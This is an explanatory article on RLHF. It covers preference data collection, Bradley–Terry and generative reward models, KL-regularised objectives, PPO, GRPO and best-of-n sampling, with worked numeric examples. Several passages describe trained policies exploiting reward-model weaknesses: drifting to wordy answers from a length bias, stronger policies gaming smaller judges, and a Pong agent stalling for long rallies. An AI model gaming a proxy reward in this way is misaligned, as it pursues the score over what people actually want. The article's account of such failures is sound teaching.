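# Aligning AI by modelling human preferences and training a policy on them

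## What does it mean to learn preferences first and train behaviour second?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. One of its main methods has two steps. Developers first collect people's judgements about which behaviour is better and fit a model to predict them, a step called preference modelling. They then train the AI system to behave in ways that the model scores highly, which is called policy learning. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT and which Anthropic, Google and Meta adopted for their own chatbots.

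In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat the two steps as "fundamental contexts" for understanding both the difficulties of alignment and the possible solutions. This is a stronger claim than that the method works, and judging it requires understanding what each step does.

### Tasks that are easy to judge and hard to write down

People can often recognise when something is done well without being able to define that in a form a computer can use. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a simulated one-legged robot has to do a backflip. Anyone can tell from a short clip whether it did one, but writing a formula for a backflip is much harder. The OpenAI researchers spent two hours on a formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a bracket of terms for its height, its backward slide and the work of its joints,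 each with a hand-picked weight. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained from human judgements. The formula had no term for elegance, and it is not obvious how to write one.

The problem is worse with a chatbot, because nobody has a formula that takes any prompt and answer and returns how helpful the answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user that they will be fine, and to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm answer acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests doing one quick run-through now, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. Most people would probably prefer the warm answer.

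If a person cannot write the formula, they might demonstrate the behaviour for the system to imitate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this fails where people cannot perform the task themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Having a person score everything the system does while it learns is also impractical, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers instead had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a model on those judgements to score the rest.

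### The working vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent (the system that acts) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions or, more exactly, gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory, written τ, is the whole sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a stretch of one. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return:

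R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest average return. In the classic setting, a designer writes the reward function by hand or uses an existing one, such as the score in a video game.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the policy is the model itself. One can treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, but the usual practice, according to Ji and colleagues, is to treat the whole answer as a single action with one reward at the end. The trajectory is then one step long, so discounting no longer matters, and training aims to maximise the average of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the score.

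A preference is a judgement that one behaviour is better than another. If a judge prefers a warm answer to a blunt one, we learn which answer the judge ranks higher, but not by how much or whether either answer is any good. A reward model turns many such judgements into scores. It is usually a neural network, and for chatbots it is typically a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number instead of text. Developers adjust it until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher scores. For example, it might give the warm answer 1.4 and the blunt answer 0.2. Only the difference between the scores carries information, because adding ten to every score would leave every comparison unchanged.

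Training increases the proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward. The true reward is what people actually want, and no one can measure it directly. The phrase "a model of human preferences" makes the two easy to confuse. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the term "reward model" because it describes the model's use as a target for optimisation without suggesting that it accurately represents human values.

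### Separating the what from the how

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, makes the clearest case for working in two steps. It divides the problem of creating agents that behave as a user intends into two parts. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a policy learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Christiano and colleagues had already described their approach as one that "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it", but the 2018 paper turned the division into a research programme.

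Training behaviour comes second because it depends on the learned preferences, but the two steps can run at the same time. In the 2017 system described in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the agent explored, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from their choices, all in parallel. The chatbot recipe in Lambert's book is more sequential. Developers teach a language model to answer questions by showing it good answers, then fit a reward model, and then run reinforcement learning.

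Leike and colleagues claimed several advantages for learning preferences separately from behaviour, the most obvious being that it saves human effort. An agent may need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, but with a reward model the user does not have to watch all of it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the behaviour people have labelled trains the reward model, while the much larger body of unlabelled behaviour still helps to train the policy.

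The user also escapes what the field calls the credit assignment problem, the puzzle of which earlier actions deserve the credit for a result. Which moves won the game of Go? A user who judges only outcomes can leave that to the learning algorithm. Someone who prefers the warm answer need not know which sentence made it better, or be able to write it. (This relies on judging being easier than doing, which does not hold for every task.)

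Keeping the objective in a separate model also lets developers test it apart from the behaviour it produces. Suppose a chatbot keeps sending blunt answers to anxious users. If the reward model scores blunt answers above warm ones, the fault lies in the preference modelling. If it scores warm answers higher and the chatbot still writes blunt ones, developers should look at the policy training. This is an advantage over a single system that mixes goal and skill, but it is easy to overstate. Leike and colleagues claimed only that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. A reward model is a large neural network, so developers can test it on examples but cannot read its objective off its weights. For some years, they also seem to have done little of this testing in public. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues complained that finished chatbots got heavy scrutiny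 while companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

The last advantage is that developers can swap in a stronger learner and keep the rest of the system. How much this helps depends on the reward model, because one that is good enough to train a weak agent may not be good enough to train a skilled one.

Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a reward function can fully specify what an agent should achieve, provided the intended behaviour is possible. Take every possible history of an agent, meaning the full record of what it observed and did, and let H be the set of histories in which it behaved as intended. If H is not empty, define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if its history so far belongs to H, and gives no reward otherwise. Any policy that is optimal for this reward function produces behaviour from H with probability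 1.

The proof is sound but establishes rather little, because nobody can write down H. It leaves open whether a network of realistic size could represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly to new cases, and whether the trained policy would come close enough to the optimum. The paper lists these gaps. Its programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough in practice, and it considers only one agent and one user, which sets aside the question of whose intentions the model should learn.

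### The chain from wants to conduct

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as three connected processes: collecting feedback, modelling reward and optimising the policy. Their notation shows how these connect. A person, ℋ, has desires that match some reward function r_ℋ. The person looks at a sample of behaviour x and gives feedback

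y = f(ℋ, x, ε)

where ε stands for random noise. Developers fit a reward model r̂ to many pairs of x and y, and then train the policy to score well on r̂. In this picture the person's desires enter at one point only, through f. The reward model has no other access to them, and reinforcement learning has access only to the reward model.

Adding people's wants at one end and the finished system's conduct at the other gives a chain of five links:

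1. What people want. This is the true reward, and everything after it is an approximation.
2. What people judge. The judgements inherit those wants only so far as the judges can see, understand and weigh up the behaviour in front of them.
3. What the reward model learns. It inherits the judgements, slips included, and has to guess about kinds of behaviour that nobody judged.
4. What the policy learns. It inherits the reward model's scores, right or wrong, and training moves it towards whatever scores highest.
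5. What the policy does in use. Its conduct inherits the habits that training formed on one set of prompts, and these may not suit a situation unlike them.

The panicking presenter from the earlier example wants tomorrow's talk to go well. A contractor compares two short answers without ever hearing how the talk went, and picks the warm one because it looks more useful. Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model learns from human approval, which an answer can win without being good.

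The reward model is now trained on a record that ranks the warm answer above the blunt one. That record alone doesn't show whether the warm answer was preferred for its kindness, its concrete advice or its length, since it is exactly twice as long. A model that simply scores longer answers higher would fit this comparison. Thousands of other comparisons would normally count against that rule, but if enough of them happen to favour the longer text, the reward model will still partly reward length. The policy then drifts towards wordiness, and a user who asks which command restarts a crashed server gets three paragraphs where one line would do.

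Each step here worked roughly as intended, and no later step corrected the error. The usual remedy is to show people samples of the wordy answers and collect new judgements, which is one reason developers often repeat the cycle.

Developers fit the reward model to predict which of two behaviours a person will prefer, but then use it to steer the training of a policy, which is a different task. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to policies that fall short of the best available.

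### Where the idea came from

Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Economists could not measure how much satisfaction a shopper got from a purchase, so Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from what people chose to buy. RLHF similarly infers preferences from a judge's choices between two clips or two answers.

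Lambert and colleagues trace the word "reward" back through psychologists' experiments on animal conditioning. The mathematics of reinforcement learning comes from control engineering, where success has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy, and a given action in a given situation earns a fixed reward. RLHF applies the engineers' methods to human preferences, which are not so well defined. People's preferences drift, and a minority of economists hold that they are prohibitively hard to measure at all, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences.

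In the late 2000s, early systems such as TAMER had people score an agent's actions directly. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaced scores with comparisons, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with introducing it independently in 2011. Early versions had people compare whole trajectories and treated the reward as a weighted sum of features researchers picked by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built on this work by using clips one or two seconds long and letting a deep neural network find the features.

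The name RLHF and the move to chatbots came later. OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 established the three-stage recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. He now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. For mathematics and other work with checkable answers, developers can use reinforcement learning with a reward based on verifying the result, without a preference model. They still use preference training for qualities such as tone and tact, which are hard to quantify and can't be checked automatically.

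## How do human comparisons become a reward model?

To build a reward model, developers sample outputs from a policy, show them to people in pairs, record which output each person prefers, and fit a model that gives the preferred outputs higher scores.

### Collecting the choices

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The system stored each answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights: (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. It discarded pairs that people could not compare. The researchers used 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes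 and five hours of human time.

With a language model, each record contains a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

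Some datasets also record how much better the winning answer is. HelpSteer3, a public set of about 40,000 comparisons, records a grade from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses these comparisons but drops the roughly 4,000 ties. Its training formula uses only which answer won, so "much better" and "slightly better" count the same.

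The information and tools available to annotators also matter. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators check three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each batch. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators had only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need. It rose by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other language models, and had to check facts and run code. The batches themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is hard to explain that way.

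### Why comparisons became the usual form of feedback

People can also teach a system by demonstrating the task, marking actions right or wrong, or giving scores. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys what each method requires of the person.

A demonstration carries the most information, since it contains every correct action. The system can copy the actions or infer a reward function that would explain them. But good demonstrations are expensive to collect, even for tasks that people can do well.

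Marking an action right or wrong takes much less skill. People make mistakes, so a method called Advise assumes that each mark is correct with some probability C and counts the marks. If an action has Δ more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, the agent chooses it with probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" marks than "wrong", this gives 0.94. The weakness is that each mark covers one action in one situation, and someone watching a robot with a dozen joints often can't tell whether a particular movement was right.

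Scores are hard to interpret, though they seem like the obvious form of feedback because the reward model has to produce a score. TAMER, one of the early systems, treated feedback of −1, 0 or +1 as the person's own reward function. Its later version, deep TAMER, became better at the task than the people who trained it, which is decent evidence that a judge need not be an expert performer. Another method, COACH, assumes that people grade relative to how the agent currently behaves, so a trainer would praise a mediocre move from a beginner but not the same move once the agent has improved. According to Zhang and colleagues, whether these algorithms learn successfully depends critically on whether the feedback has the meaning that the algorithm assumes.

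A comparison avoids much of this. The same person judges both outputs at the same moment, so it matters less whether that person is a harsh or generous grader. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons can also be easier for a network to fit, though this depends on the task. The researchers tested this without human error by using a scripted judge that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

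Another reason to use comparisons for chatbots, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, is that ranking two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Comparisons also make it easier to combine different kinds of judges. Liu and colleagues note that scoring answers one at a time had worked better in some other projects, but they chose comparisons because they were combining human annotators with language models and saw no practical way to hold both to one scoring standard.

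Each comparison provides very little information, so developers need many of them and want each to be quick. In a 2017 study, longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, while people judging very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### From choices to scores

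The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B, given prompt x, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. For video clips, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip.

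Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

This is the negative of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what people actually chose.

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2 and the Zuma answer at 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the Ramaphosa answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they prefer the Zuma answer. Training then shifts the scores to reduce the loss. Agreement with the prediction widens the gap a little, and disagreement narrows it by more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the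 gap is 0.27 in size in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

These pushes explain how the network can learn the size of the gap between two scores from choices that record only which answer was preferred. If 73 people out of 100 prefer the Ramaphosa answer, the pushes cancel at a gap of about 1. If 88 prefer it, they cancel at a gap of about 2. If all 100 prefer it, they never cancel, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. In a real dataset most pairs get only one judgement, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and developers have to keep it from becoming overconfident. A tie gives each answer a weight of ½, which pulls the two scores together.

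The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the result. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward model may give its best answer on one prompt a 5 and its best answer on another a −3, but the first isn't necessarily better. Developers therefore put the scores on a common scale before using them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of zero and a fixed spread. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same prompt. Because the scale has no fixed minimum, it penalises answers that slip into another language by giving them the lowest score in the current batch minus ten.

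Adding a constant to the reward can do more harm when an agent acts over many steps, because a positive constant added at every step would reward the agent for prolonging the episode. Christiano and colleagues made all episodes the same length, mainly so that an early ending could not reveal the task, which also removes this incentive.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single hidden score, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, so A scores 2 higher than C and should beat it 88% of the time. Real judgements don't have to follow this pattern, and if two groups of people want different things, a single score for each answer may not describe both.

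The formula also assumes that the noise in people's choices depends only on the gap in scores. If the gap is the same, it predicts the same share of mistakes for two one-line greetings as for two long mathematical proofs, although we would expect more mistakes with the proofs. When the gap is large, it predicts almost no mistakes. At a gap of 5, for example, it predicts fewer than one mistaken judgement in a hundred, which doesn't account for contractors who accidentally press the wrong key.

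Adding up the losses of separate comparisons treats each judgement as independent. That assumption fails when one contractor judges hundreds of pairs and consistently prefers bullet points, or when many pairs come from near-identical prompts. Ten thousand such judgements hold less information than ten thousand independent ones, and the loss cannot account for this.

The formula is still useful. It is easy to fit, and when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it reduces to logistic regression, a well-understood statistical method. But a low loss shows only that the model predicts people's choices well, which does not establish that it has recovered what they want.

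### The additions of 2017, and choosing what to ask

Christiano and colleagues changed the basic method in several ways. They trained an ensemble of reward predictors, usually three, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They then put the predictors' outputs on the same scale and averaged them.

To allow for wrong key presses, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, so it stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The earlier example barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.71. But with a gap of 5, the allowance reduces the loss from a single contrary judgement from 5.0 to 2.9. The loss from any one judgement can't exceed 3.0, so a few careless answers can't move the scores far.

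The researchers also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show people. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each predictor predict the winner, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This makes sense because a pair on which all the predictions agree probably adds little information. However, the researchers called the method a crude approximation and reported that in some tasks it made performance worse than picking pairs at random. They did not establish why, but one plausible reason is that the predictions differ on odd or confusing clips, and judgements of those may not help with ordinary behaviour. Ideally, the system would choose pairs by how much each answer is expected to improve it, but the researchers left that to future work.

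The timing of the comparisons mattered a lot. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any, which led to very long rallies. The researchers recommended collecting comparisons throughout training, and asked for them less often as training went on.

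In newer work, researchers use the reward model's known mistakes to choose which comparisons to ask about. Liu and colleagues run their current reward model on comparisons that people have already checked, then search a large pool of unchecked comparisons for similar ones. They retrieve eight for each comparison the model gets wrong. When the model predicts correctly with probability p, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a correct prediction at 0.73 adds three. Unlike the 2017 method, this needs a trusted set of human labels to begin with.

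### Scalar heads and generative judges

In 2025 and 2026, developers build reward models in two main ways, which *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative and generative. The discriminative kind, usually called a scalar reward model, is a language model with a new last layer. A language model turns text into a list of numbers (8,192 of them in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and its output layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace the output layer with a set of weights that combines the list into one number, the score. They then train the whole network on the Bradley–Terry loss.

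A reward model's accuracy depends on the language model it is trained from. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion, and the smaller models relied more on an answer's style than on its overall quality. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a newer reasoning model, scored 46.4%, worse than guessing, but reached 91.7% with its reasoning mode switched off. The paper suggests that Qwen3's makers may have tuned it for mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences. Training for one pass through the data worked best.

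A generative reward model keeps its output layer and writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another Nvidia recipe, describes how to train one. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Reinforcement learning trains the judge to match human labels, with the reward

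R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

If people gave scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the judge writes 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2 because its second score and its ranking are each off by one. This method drops the Bradley–Terry formula and uses the absolute scores that comparisons were supposed to replace, alongside the ranking. The training data includes each pair in both orders, because a judge may otherwise learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

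A judge can also just say "yes" or "no", and *RLBFF* (2025) shows how to turn that into a score. The model reads an answer and a principle the answer should satisfy, and the score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". The score is 2.2 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and zero if the two are equally likely.

Reasoning takes much more computing than scalar scoring. A scalar model's score takes about as much as generating one token, while a generative judge may write paragraphs. If the judge compares answers in pairs, sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the answers in a ring and compares each with the next, which cuts this to 16 comparisons, each judged in both orders. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every answer with one fixed answer from another model, and penalises the judge during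 its training for reasoning at length.

It is not clear whether generative or Bradley–Terry reward models are better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative judges handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley–Terry models did. But Liu and colleagues used only the Bradley–Terry loss, and their best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks and beat the generative reward models they compared it with. They had far more data than most, so the result may be due more to the data than to the type of model. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with objectively correct verdicts, their model scored 83.4, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting and was well ahead on reasoning and code. That fits the idea that writing out an assessment helps most when the judge has to work something out.

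Nvidia has moved towards generative judges. The first *Nemotron-Cascade* used a scalar model, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaced it with a generative one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a larger judge because its developers found that stronger policies increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller reward models. Developers can also change what this judge rewards by giving it written principles, without retraining it. Scalar models remain in use, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, takes its rewards from an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Liu and colleagues released.

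### Where current recipes get their labels

Reward models learn from existing datasets and synthetic comparisons as well as new human judgements. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains its reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers. About 10,000 come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, both with human labels. The developers generated the other 36,000 or so. They rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic, had a stronger language model answer the rewritten version, and paired the result with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt. The weaker model's answer is automatically labelled the better one because it addresses the original prompt. Using the stronger model for the worse answer keeps the pair from being too easy, since the reward model can't simply learn to prefer better writing.

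Liu and colleagues work on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million. People took part in eight rounds of checking that built up about 1 million pairs, and language models and earlier reward models filtered the rest. The filtering seems essential, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on their starting model. Using language models alone for the checking was not enough. In a test on the first round, checking by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, while checking by people raised it by 2.3.

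Developers training a generative judge also need written assessments, which most preference datasets lack. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) takes comparisons from four public sources covering conversation, mathematics and code, and has a large language model write an assessment of each pair. The developers discard any example where the assessment's verdict contradicts the dataset's label, which leaves about 109,000 examples. This removes many wrong labels, but also correctly labelled pairs that the language model misjudged.

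## How is a policy trained on a learned reward, and does it work?

Developers train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become less reliable for answers unlike those. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a policy trained on the score alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. To prevent this, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it learns to imitate good answers.

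### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, developers want the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here, E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers y that the policy writes, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the distance moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

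The sum runs over all possible answers. Each term compares an answer's probability under the two policies, weighted by how often the trained policy gives that answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if training makes the policy drop answers that together had half the probability and give each of the others twice as often, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the policy starts giving an answer that the reference policy would never give, the KL is infinite.

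This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide each value by it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back in gives

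J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best choice. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot can give the panicking presenter only three answers: a blunt one, a polite but vague one, and a warm one.

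| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Vague | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Warm | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each by 2.79 gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a KL of 0.32 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.76, but the KL nearly triples to 0.92.

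Giving the warm answer every time would earn a reward of 2, but the KL would be log 5, or 1.61. At β = 1, the objective would then be 0.39, which is worse than both the 0.70 from leaving the policy alone and the optimum of 1.03.

In this solution, adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the policy, because Z changes by the same factor as each answer's weight. This is convenient, since comparisons between answers can't determine that constant. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so how close a given β keeps the policy to the reference model depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

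If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the answer's reward. Reward training can therefore make good answers more common, but only if the reference model can already produce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that reinforcement learning in general cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. This is partly why developers run SFT first.

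### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and Z includes all of them. Developers instead sample some answers and adjust the policy a little at a time. The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
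2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Averaged over the policy's answers, this subtraction is exactly the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value function or critic, predicts the result from the prompt and the text so far. The difference between the actual and predicted results is called the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
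5. After a few adjustments, the program discards the batch and the policy writes new answers.

Suppose the warm answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and the policy is three times as likely to write that answer as the reference policy. The penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, which leaves a reward of 1.89. If the critic predicted 1.20, the advantage is 0.69, and the policy becomes more likely to write the warm answer.

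The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each adjustment. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and a token whose probability was 0.10, a positive advantage stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.12, and a negative one stops once it falls to 0.08. The limit is there because the advantages came from the old policy's answers and may not hold for a very different policy.

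Clipping restrains how far the policy moves in each round of updates, whereas the KL penalty restrains its total distance from the reference policy. With clipping alone, the policy could still move a long way over many small rounds.

PPO requires a lot of computing resources. Liu, Shi and Sun attribute this to repeated sampling and the need to train a value function. Developers typically have to run four networks (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic). Liu, Shi and Sun also note that the choice of β can materially change how the finished model behaves.

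### Group-relative methods

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the program then makes clipped updates much as in PPO. Comparing answers within a group suits a learned reward, because its scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so developers often filter such prompts out.

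Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small grading errors when the scores are noisy. *Rufus-Air* gives an example in which one of 16 answers scores higher than the rest. Its advantage is 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by 0.1, so a small grading error can change the policy as much as a real success. The paper also tests this on a search agent trained on a language model's grades. Over the course of training, the version that only subtracted the mean scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, while the version that also divided by the standard deviation scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

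Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also leave out the division in *Olmo 3*, their paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They remove the KL penalty as well, calling its removal common practice, and report that this led to neither overoptimisation nor unstable training.

Without the penalty, the ideal policy would give only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Only the clipping, the learning rate and the decision when to stop would limit how far training moves the policy in that direction. Dropping the penalty seems to have been safe for Olmo 3, but most of its rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction following, which are harder to fool than a learned reward, so I would not assume that the result carries over to RLHF. Even in the search training, where a judge compared answers with known correct ones, the Amazon team kept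 a small penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Without it, the policy's entropy (a measure of how random its choices are) drifted from 0.72 to 1.12, compared with a rise to only 0.94 when the penalty was kept.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

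This selection produces a new distribution over answers, and we can work out its KL from the reference policy. Assume that no two answers tie, and let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so

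KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a KL of 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. It overstates the KL when answers repeat or tie. With the three answers in the earlier example, best-of-4 picks the warm one 59% of the time, the vague one 35% and the blunt one 6%, so the KL is 0.56 nats rather than 0.64.

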